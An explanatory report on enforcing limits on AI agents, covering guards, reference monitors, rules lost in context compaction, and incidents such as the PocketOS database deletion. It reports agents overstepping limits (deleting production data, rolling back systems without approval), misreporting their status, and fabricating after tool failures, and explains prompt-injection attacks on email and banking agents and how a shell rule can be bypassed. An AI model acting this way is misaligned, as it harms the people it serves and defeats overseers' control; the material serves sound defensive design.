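# Making runtime constraints on AI agents hold against false context, hostile tool outputs and failures in connected systems

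## What does it mean for a constraint on an agent to be enforced?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats until the job is finished. Companies give agents tools that edit files, send email, issue refunds and delete records, so an agent's mistakes can do damage outside the conversation. Whoever deploys an agent (its operator) therefore usually wants limits on what it may do while it runs. Some limits exist only as sentences in the agent's instructions, while others are conditions in ordinary software that every action has to pass. The two kinds behave differently when the agent is working from false information, when an attacker has written part of what it reads, or when a system it depends on breaks.

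Take an agent that tidies a company's backups. Old copies of a database pile up, storage costs money, and the agent's job is to delete the copies that nobody needs. It may delete a backup only if a newer backup has passed verification and the owner of the data has approved the deletion. This can go wrong in at least three ways:

- The agent wrongly believes that the newer backup exists, perhaps because it started one an hour ago and never saw it fail.
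- A file that the agent reads while working falsely states that the owner approved.
- A failing storage service returns an old list, which still shows a newer backup that has since disappeared.

In all three cases, the agent deletes a backup it should have kept, even though it is following the rule as far as it can tell.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, here called the runtime, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the runtime carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

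The model only produces text. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, say `delete_backup` and the number of a backup, and nothing happens to the backup until the runtime executes the call. Ordinary software therefore always runs between the model's choice of an action and the action itself.

The model's view of the world is just as narrow. It consists of the context, which is all the text the model receives before it chooses its next action. The operator's rules, the user's request, file contents and tool outputs are all part of one sequence. Codex tags each item with a role, such as "developer" or "user", to indicate how much weight the model should give it. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that these role markers are part of the same text, and that an attacker can imitate them.

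Software can intervene at several points in the loop. It can filter what enters the context, or attach integrity labels that record how far each piece of data is trusted. It can inspect a tool call before passing it on. It can also work beneath the tools, in the operating system, to control which files and network addresses a running program can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the last two methods. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's permission rules run inside its own process before a tool starts, while the operating system's kernel applies the sandbox to shell commands and every process they launch, regardless of what those commands do. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the sandbox's limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

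A monitor placed lower in the system detects every action but loses much of the information about what each action means. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the system's input and output layer, on the grounds that a monitor at the tool layer sees only the actions an agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", a tool-layer monitor may miss a deletion inside the script. At the disk, the deletion is visible as a request to remove a file, but the request doesn't show whether the file is the last good copy of the payroll database or whether its owner agreed to lose it.

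### Declared boundaries and enforced constraints

A constraint on an agent is enforced when software outside the model applies it, whatever the model believes or intends. If an operator only writes "Never delete a backup unless a newer one is verified and the owner has approved" in the agent's instructions, that is a declared boundary, which holds only if the model follows it. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, where permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in the prompt or in the project's file of standing instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

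Declared boundaries are still worth having, because an agent that knows the rule will usually look for the newer backup first instead of proposing deletions that the runtime is bound to refuse. But the model has to decide from its context whether the conditions are met, and "The owner approved this on Tuesday" reads the same whether or not it is true. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gives this as the security reason for moving enforcement outside the model, since a model cannot verify claims of authority in content that arrives through its memory.

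The constraint is enforced when the runtime checks the approvals system before every deletion and refuses the deletion if it finds no approval. A careful model might check the system itself, which would catch some errors, but as long as the model decides whether to check, the boundary is only declared. Anthropic makes the same distinction for hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs every time it reaches fixed points in its operation, without relying on the model to choose to run them.

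Bhattarai and Vu divide the work into three phases. The model proposes an action in a structured form, a checker that contains no language model decides whether to authorise it, and a trusted adapter executes what the checker has authorised. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built on a similar separation between what a model proposes and what the host application authorises. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee covers only which actions are executed, so the model may keep proposing forbidden deletions, but none will be carried out. The guarantee does not cover harm from permitted actions, such as when an agent authorised to send email sends a harmful one.

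### The guard

A guard is a check that allows or rejects one proposed tool call before it takes effect. It is a function of the proposed tool *u*, its arguments *x* and the current state *s*:

*g*(*u*, *x*, *s*) ∈ {allow, reject}

For the backup agent, *g*(delete, *b*, *s*) returns "allow" if the state *s* contains both a verified backup *b′* of the same data, newer than *b*, and an unused approval from the owner to delete *b*. Otherwise it returns "reject". The inputs do not include the model's confidence, its reasons or its account of what has happened so far.

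Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, build a guard of this kind in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their state has two parts: facts that a trusted adapter reads from the system that owns them, and a history of earlier events that the monitor keeps for itself. The history is necessary because some rules concern the past. Whether an approval is unused, for example, depends on what the agent has already done with it. The decision then combines four conditions:

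allow ⇔ (at least one permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (the evaluation ran without error)

In most designs, the function is meant to be deterministic. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires that the same inputs always produce the same decision, which rules out using a language model anywhere in the evaluation. It also adds a third outcome, "escalate". Claude Code's "ask" rules are similar in that they pause a call until a person confirms it. Under the definition above, such a pause is a rejection that lasts until the state includes the person's approval.

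The arguments belong in the function because approving a tool is different from approving a call. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, shows this with an assistant that answers email. Alice, its user, approves a reply, and her approval covers the next message the assistant sends, whatever that message contains. An instruction hidden in an incoming email gets the assistant to send her private data before the reply. The monitor allows that message because an approval is waiting, then blocks Alice's reply because the approval has been used. If she approves the exact contents instead, the monitor allows the injected message only if it is identical to the reply she approved. In the same way, an owner who approves "a deletion" has approved whichever backup the agent names next, so the approval has to name the backup.

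A guard can also enforce its rule perfectly and still protect nothing if the rule is wrong. If the backup rule left out the words "of the same data", the guard would allow the deletion given a fresh, verified copy of an unrelated database. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) state in *Agenra* that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. It is just as easy to write a rule that is too strict. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by his criterion, so whether the agent can still do its work must be checked separately.

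### A test for enforcement

A constraint on an agent is enforced only if whatever has misled the agent cannot also affect the constraint's rule, the facts used to check it, or the point where it is applied. A software check alone does not guarantee this.

The facts a rule depends on are the easiest part to overlook. For example, the deletion tool could have a field called `owner_approved`, and the guard could reject any call in which the field is not set to "true". The model cannot skip this check, but it fills in the field itself. An agent that has read the false note about the owner's approval writes "true", so the guard allows the call and the backup is deleted. The rule and the point of application were sound, but the attacker still controlled the result of the check. Sankar and colleagues close this gap by never letting the agent write policy rules or approval records. They also don't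 count a claim in the agent's context that the customer has already agreed as a fact.

Reading facts from the system that owns them does not settle everything either, since that system may be the thing that has failed. If the storage service returns an old list to the agent, it may well return the same old list to the guard. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a parallel case, in which a compromised address directory supplies a wrong address and the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking addresses up. So the test always concerns a particular source of error, and one guard can pass it for a planted file and fail it for an outage. For the backup agent it comes out as follows, assuming that the agent has no other way to delete a backup:

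| Where the conditions are checked | Agent's false belief | False note in a file | Old list from storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, from its instructions | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| By a guard, from fields the agent fills in | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| By a guard, from the storage list and the approvals system | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| By a guard that opens and verifies the newer backup itself and reads the approvals system | Holds | Holds | Holds |

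The assumption about other routes may not hold. An agent with command-line access might remove the backup file directly without calling `delete_backup`, and the guard on that tool would then have nothing to inspect. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against a shell command matches the text of the command, so a rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Its documentation states that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and recommends the sandbox for that purpose. A sandbox may not cover every tool either. In Codex, according to Bolin, it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

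### The reference monitor

The problem predates language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that a malicious user could write a program to bypass the operating system's controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a component called the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against what the program's user is authorised to do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements the monitor.

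The guard must be tamper-proof. An agent with permission to edit files must not be able to edit the guard's rules or the record of approvals. The guard must also always be invoked, a requirement Anderson extended even to the operating system's own programs. Every way the backup agent could delete something, including the command line and any script it writes, has to go through the guard. The guard must also be small enough for people to analyse and test. Anderson noted that operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, which made them practically impossible to validate, whereas the backup rule would fit on a page. A second language model acting as judge would not meet this requirement, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) observes that even using a language model to write the policy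 makes the requirement harder to meet.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) illustrates the requirements in a system for agents. Its monitor is the only path between the model and the tool server, runs in a separate process whose rules the agent cannot change, and has a policy of four deterministic layers that a developer can test one at a time.

Tamper-proofing stops an agent from changing the rule, and constant invocation stops it from bypassing the check. None of Anderson's requirements covers whether the facts used in the check are true. This gap was smaller in 1972, when those facts were largely a table of who could use what, stored on the computer itself. An agent's permissions often depend on events elsewhere, such as whether last night's backup finished. Sankar and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on every consequential call passing through the monitor and on the monitor's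 observations matching the real state of the environment.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collects eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which recur throughout the work on agents.

Least privilege means that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges that its job requires. The backup agent needs to list backups and delete from one store, but it does not need a password for the live database and probably does not need a general command line. An operator can grant such narrow rights in several ways, such as through capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that name an object and prove the right to use it. Least privilege is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time, since a guard cannot wrongly approve a call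 that the agent has no means of making.

Complete mediation means that the system checks whether every access to every object is authorized. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked, but Saltzer and Schroeder also warn about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the owner approves a deletion in the morning and withdraws the approval at noon, a guard that read the approvals only at the start of the session will still allow the deletion in the afternoon, so the guard has to read them again before each action.

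Fail-safe defaults mean that a system denies access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to find, because somebody soon complains when a missing permission blocks something legitimate, whereas a missing prohibition lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. A guard that lists forbidden deletion commands will sooner or later miss one, but a guard that permits only `delete_backup`, under its conditions, does not need a complete list of forbidden commands.

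When a check cannot be completed, a fail-closed guard refuses the action and a fail-open guard allows it. A guard can fail open by accident. Suppose the rule also requires that no legal hold applies to the backup, and the register of legal holds does not respond. A carelessly written guard finds no hold and allows the deletion. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing data as an error rather than as "false", and by refusing any call whose evaluation contains an error. Refusing the deletion wastes some storage until the register comes back, but this does much less harm than losing records that a court has ordered the company to keep.

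## What happens when the boundary is only written in the agent's instructions?

For a boundary written only in the agent's instructions to hold, its text must be in the context when the agent chooses an action, the model must give it more weight than the goal, and any other agent that takes over part of the work must receive it. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary use, without an attacker.

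### How compaction loses a rule

A long job produces more text than a model can read at once, so runtimes use context compaction. When the context is nearly full, the runtime has a model summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. The summary naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains to be done. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything until I confirm" is neither, so the summary can leave it out and still seem complete.

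In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had frontier models rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new program from the old one. On average, the summary lacked about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. More frequent compaction hardly affected how well the agents did the job, because an agent can reread its own files to check its progress. But a rule the user stated once in conversation may not be in any file. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

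When context compaction drops a rule from an agent's instructions, the agent sometimes breaks it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. The summary had kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports a similar difference across several models, with no violations in 90 runs where the rule survived compaction and violations in 38% of the 315 runs where it did not.

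In *Governance Decay*, compaction raised violations of an organisation's own policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Training already makes models refuse many plainly harmful requests, but it doesn't teach them that a particular company wants the data owner's approval before a deletion. Most of the limits an operator needs to write down are specific to the organisation, like this one.

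Estimates of how often compaction loses a rule vary widely. The compactors that Wang and colleagues tested, mostly open-weight models, kept 17% of such rules on average. The frontier models in Salle and colleagues' test kept about two thirds at the first compaction. The effect on behaviour is less clear outside the laboratory. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 29% of the rules that compaction had dropped and 19% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

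### FORGE-Bench

These studies let compaction take its course. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, instead removed the limits deliberately, to find out when a missing limit leads to harm. The researchers, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, built a simulated workplace, FORGE-Bench, in which they could switch three factors on and off separately:

- **Goal pressure:** the task comes with a deadline, a storage shortage or some other reason to hurry.
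- **Constraint degradation:** partway through, a summary replaces the history and leaves out what the agent must not do.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** after the normal steps, a tool appears that would let the agent cross the boundary.

The operator's actual policy never changed, and the agent could end every task safely, if necessary by asking a person or reporting that the work was blocked. Ying and colleagues counted a violation only when an unauthorised action changed something in the simulated environment, so considering a forbidden action, or trying one and failing, did not count.

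The first study combined the three factors in all eight possible ways, across six kinds of work and five models (deepseek-v4-flash, glm-5.3-flash, gpt-5.6-luna, hy4-preview and minimax-m2.7). With five repeats of each combination, this came to 1,200 runs. Pooling the runs with and without pressure gives 300 per cell:

| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in view | 0% | 9.33% |
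| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, since an agent cannot take an unauthorised action that does not exist. The second column is more informative. Removing the limits there raised violations by almost 46 percentage points. With the limits missing and the unsafe action available, pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, and one of the five models broke the limits slightly less often under pressure.

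The second study tested the most dangerous combination (pressure, missing limits and an available unsafe action) in ten new kinds of work, including refunds, account suspensions and database administration. Agents crossed the boundary in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged across models from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7, and across tasks from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back a production system. A repeat of all 250 runs used the same pressure and unsafe tools but kept the original limits in view throughout, and the violation rate fell to zero.

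That comparison changed two things at once, because the agents with the limits in view also kept their full history. A final study separated the two with 100 new runs, in four of the ten kinds of work, that used a compacted summary preserving the limits. None of these runs ended in a violation, compared with 87% of runs whose summary omitted the limits. In this setting, then, compaction led to violations only when it removed the limits.

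An agent can break the operator's limits when a shortened summary leaves them out. In one of the rollback runs, the operator told the agent to prepare a rollback of a failed deployment but not execute it, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. The summary recorded the goal, the failed check and the fact that "a direct rollback target is available", but not the operator's limits. On its next turn, hy4-preview rolled back the production system. When the summary also included the limits, the same model asked the release owner for permission. The agents' status messages do not reveal the problem. In another task, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn.

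The researchers themselves removed the limits from the summaries, so the rates of 55%, 62% and 87% describe only what happens once a limit is gone. How often agents cross boundaries in real use also depends on how often compaction drops the limit and how often an unsafe action is available.

### Limits that compete with the goal

The 9.33% in the first study is 28 runs in which the agent broke a limit that was still in its context. The published counts by task and model add up only if all 28 came from a single task, in which the agent had to recover a missing research file. An outside registry could supply the file, but the agent was allowed to use only its own laboratory's resources and had to report that it was blocked if the documented checks failed. The models deepseek-v4-flash and minimax-m2.7 each crossed the boundary in all ten runs, gpt-5.6-luna did so in eight of ten, and the other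 two models did so in none.

A likely reason is that the agent could not complete the task without breaking the limit. In the rollback task, a cautious agent could hand the decision to the release owner and the job might still get done, but here it had to report failure while a solution was available. If this explanation is right, a written limit is weakest when it is the only obstacle to the agent's goal.

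Limits can also lose force as a conversation gets longer, even without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that several models followed prohibitions less often as the number of turns grew, but kept following requirements to do something. For instance, they nearly always followed an instruction to begin each reply with a status label. An operator who sees the label on every reply could easily assume that the agent is still following the prohibitions too. One model, Gemma 4 31B, had almost no violations in 363 trials.

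Repeating the rule helps, but not always enough. When Wang and colleagues restated the email rule in the first message after compaction, the share of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30% to 13%. They also built a separate extractor that collects such rules from the conversation and attaches them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the rules. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes a two-layer defence. A language model improves the declared boundary by tracking the safety rules and restoring the relevant ones when a new task arrives. A deterministic check then enforces a constraint on each action before it runs.

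### Limits that do not reach the next agent

A main agent often splits a job into parts and starts a sub-agent for each one. Each sub-agent has its own context, which may contain only what the main agent writes to it. Suppose the backup agent asks a sub-agent to "free 200 gigabytes by removing old copies". If the message leaves out the rule about verified replacements and the owner's approval, the sub-agent has no declared boundary, even if the operator stated it clearly to the backup agent.

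Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the general problem constraint drift: a safety limit loses its force as it passes through memory, delegation, communication and tool use. They describe five forms:

- In **memory drift**, a summary omits or blurs the rule, so that "do not delete outside auth" (a folder of login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
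- In **authority drift**, a permission grows as one agent hands it to another, and leave to inspect a configuration turns into leave to edit it.
- In **information-flow drift**, sensitive content slips into an internal message or a tool's arguments.
- In **accountability drift**, the log records an action but not the evidence that anyone had authorised it.
- In **utility-induced drift**, the system gets better results by treating a limit as a cost, for example by deleting a failing test before reporting success.

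The paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how often each form occurs. It proposes that the runtime store each limit as a signed record instead of treating it as part of the conversation. Each record would have a scope, a version and an expiry date. The runtime would pass it on with any delegated task and check critical actions against the current record. A helper would then work under the owner-approval rule even if the main agent didn't mention it.

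### Permissions derived from a summary

Compaction can even undo a constraint that software enforces, if the software takes its rules from the conversation. Progent, a defence for agents, derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and blocks all others. It treats the request as the user's own words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the summary replaced the user's message, so a program that reads the user's request from there will get text written by a model.

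In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an attacker's instruction to send money, and Progent refuses the transfer because answering the question requires no payment. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent derives a new policy from it that permits only one transfer, to the attacker. In another test, the user had named a payee and later asked the agent to pay the rent, but a planted notice gave a different account. Policies derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed one.

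Progent normally derives its policy only once per session, which would avoid this problem, but then the agent can do little that the first request did not cover. In sessions with two requests, agents completed the second in 7 of 60 cases under a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 when Progent derived a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues still derive new policies, but give the policy generator only the user's exact words, while the agent continues to read the summary. The runtime cryptographically tags each user message when it arrives and preserves its exact words through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. With this change, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs.

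### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

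The agent's instructions told it never to guess, and not to run destructive or irreversible commands in git (the tool that tracks changes to code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the git rule did not literally cover what the agent did, although the rule's purpose clearly did.

The credentials available to the agent allowed far more than its instructions did. In a file unrelated to its task, the agent found an access token for Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. One request with this token deleted the production data, and the backups seemed to go with it, since Railway kept them in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

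*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own version of events, agrees with Crane's on the main points. The token had access to the whole account, and the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The two versions differ on whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that single-project tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious.

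Crane at first believed that his newest usable backup was three months old. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that he confirmed the following Monday that Railway had recovered the data. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked it why it had deleted the volume. In it, the agent lists the rules it broke and says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model can produce a plausible explanation like this whether or not the explanation is true, so the confession is weak evidence about the cause. The token's permissions are much better established, and they point to remedies that don't depend on the cause. A token limited to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have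 made it easy to reverse.

### Taking the tool away

An operator can also remove the forbidden action from the agent's reach. Uppala (2026) tested this in *Prompts Don't Protect*, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for finding and calling tools. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role. For example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer ordered an analytics agent to issue a refund. The agent saw between 71 and 182 tools. In the first condition, it had no guidance about which tools it could use. In the second, its prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy between the agent and the tools removed unauthorised tools from the list before the model saw it, and also checked each call the agent made.

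| Share of tasks with an unauthorised call | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy removes the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In Uppala's experiment, models chose forbidden tools at rates of 48.5 to 68.5% without any guidance and 4 to 37% with a written allowlist. The higher range is sometimes misreported. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites it as the result of "prompt-only control", and Uppala's own abstract says that models chose forbidden tools this often even when explicitly instructed not to.

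Even those lower figures probably overstate the problem for current agents, because all three models are small and Uppala forced them to call a tool on every task. In a separate test, the models were free to call no tool, and no permitted tool could satisfy the requests. Under the written allowlist, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with only 13% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds per request in a local test. With the proxy, success on permitted tasks rose from 77.9% under the written allowlist to 82.1% for Llama, but fell from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen. Uppala attributes such differences to the model seeing a different set of tools, since the proxy refused no permitted call.

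Some limits cannot work as instructions. Lee and Lee tested a requirement to keep protected data fields away from the model. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt stated the requirement, and in none when software removed them from the tool's response. But the software removed only the fields named in its rule, so the model still received sensitive values in all seven cases where they appeared elsewhere.

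### Why a measured zero is not a guarantee

There is a good case for written limits. When the limits were in the context, none of the 250 runs in FORGE-Bench's ten later tasks ended in a violation, and neither did any run in *Governance Decay*, which tested seven models. Models are also improving, and Gemma 4 31B shows that prohibitions do not always lose their effect in long conversations. Lee and Lee cite an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident in which agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. According to that report, the system prompt and the other software around OpenAI's deployed models can reduce the measured tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A written limit can also cover situations nobody has thought to build a guard for. An operator who keeps the limits in the context can expect far fewer violations than one who lets compaction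 drop them.

A rate of zero in a test is still an estimate. If *n* independent runs produce no violation, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 250 runs, this is about 1.2%. Even a small rate makes a violation likely over enough opportunities, because an agent that violates its limits with probability *p* at each opportunity will do so at least once in *N* opportunities with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand opportunities is 63%.

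The 250 runs aren't fully independent either, because they consist of ten tasks that five models each repeated five times. As evidence about untested tasks, they are closer to ten observations than to 250, and zero failures in ten observations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Such failures do occur in FORGE-Bench itself, where three of the five models broke a plainly visible limit while searching for the missing research file. The estimate is even less useful against an attacker, who looks for situations in which the model fails rather than sampling situations at random.

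The proxy's zero, by contrast, comes from software outside the model, so it doesn't depend on which model Uppala tested or how many tasks he tried. As with any reference monitor, it holds only if every call goes through the proxy. It also holds only if the records of which tools each role may use are correct and nobody has stolen the key that signs the agents' identities. These conditions can fail too, but an operator can inspect them before the agent starts work.

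## How does false information lead an agent over a boundary without an attacker?

An agent can know its operator's limit, try to follow it and still cross it, because most limits depend on facts that the agent can get wrong. The backup agent crosses its limit this way when it wrongly believes that a newer copy exists.

In the notation for guards, *s* is the actual state. An agent that applies the rule for itself has only *ŝ*, the state as its context describes it. It crosses the boundary while following the rule whenever

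*g*(*u*, *x*, *ŝ*) = allow and *g*(*u*, *x*, *s*) = reject

The error is in *ŝ*. The rule *g* is the same in both cases, so wording it more clearly doesn't help. The error can enter *ŝ* without an attacker when the agent invents a detail, misreads the result of an action, or relies on an outdated memory, or when its operator tells it something false.

### Invented details

A language model that doesn't know a file path, a column name or an account number may make up one that looks right. Often this does no harm, since a path that doesn't exist returns an error and the agent tries again. It becomes a problem when the invented name produces a plausible result. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes models that guessed a column name in a database, such as `age` where the real column was `AGE_YRS`. Their code was also written to handle missing columns without crashing, so it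 returned an average of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers. If an agent allowed to close only accounts with no recent orders made the same mistake with the orders column, every account would appear eligible for closure.

Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for software packages, ready-made components that programmers download from public registries and a coding agent can install with a single command. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, almost 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of the package mentions were for packages that did not exist, and all five models named the same 104 nonexistent packages. Churilov tested answers to single questions, so an agent that looks up a package before naming it may do better.

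If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails and the agent finds out, but if somebody has, the agent installs and runs a stranger's code. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the names its detector flagged were already real packages, low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An agent told to install only packages that exist in the registry could install any of these without breaking that rule.

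### A failed command taken as a success

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, asked it to rename a folder and move the folder's contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells the events from his post-mortem.

1. The agent noted, correctly, that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed to create a new folder and move the files there.
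2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.
3. It moved the files one at a time. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the destination's name. Each file therefore overwrote the one before, and only the last survived.
4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. It looked for the files in a folder that had never existed, and then told him that it had lost his data.

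Gupta concluded that the loss happened because the agent never read the disk after writing to it to confirm that the folder was there. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that he has since deleted his GitHub post about the loss. Readers now depend largely on reports that quoted the post.

None of the commands was a deletion, so even if Gupta had told the agent never to delete a file, it could have run the same commands without appearing to break the rule. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* pointed out that Windows would have returned an error if the destination had ended with a backslash.

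Experiments confirm that agents fabricate much less often when a tool's error is visible. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the failure was explicit in the tool's response. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut these false answers by about a factor of ten. Similarly, in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused outright, but fabricated an answer in up to 38% of runs when it returned partial data.

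A command can also succeed and do more than the agent intended. A reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, explains that certain combinations of quotation marks can reduce the path in a delete command to the root of the drive. Windows then deletes far more than the one folder that the agent's context records as deleted.

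### Outdated memory

A fact can become false between the time an agent stores it and the time it uses it. Suppose an agent notes in January that a test database contains only dummy data and that anyone may wipe it. In March the team puts a pilot customer on that database. The announcement is about the customer and doesn't mention wiping the database, so the agent has to infer that its old note no longer holds.

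*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 conflicts between old memories and new evidence, on everyday topics. It tested whether a model could tell that an earlier belief was outdated, reject a question that assumed it, and act on the new facts without prompting. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. They also struggled to recognize when one change should invalidate related memories, which is what the agent with the test database would have to do.

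An agent can do the same damage when its record of what exists is wrong. Fortune (2026) reports on a developer named Grigorev, whose agent erased a production system after a setup mistake on a new laptop gave it wrong information about what was safe to delete.

### A wrong statement by the operator

The operator can put false information into the context. A model has good reason to trust what its operator tells it and often can't easily check it. In several cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access. The outside company that built the tests had misconfigured them and left the internet open, and the models attacked real organisations.

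### Why the agent rarely notices

Once an agent has recorded in its context that it created a folder, it plans its next step as if the folder exists, even if it doesn't. *FAMA* (2026) describes agents that misread a tool's output and based later calls on the misreading, although the correct information was still in the context. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the agents that fabricated had accepted the faulty data when they first received it, before any retry. Common agent designs encourage such errors because, according to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), they treat a tool's response as an accurate account of what happened and make no allowance for one that is missing, late or inconsistent with the system's real state.

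If an agent wrongly believes its owner has approved a deletion, the rule requiring approval doesn't alert it to the mistake. The agent would have a reason to stop and ask if it knew approval was missing, but it thinks every condition is met and so has no reason to check again.

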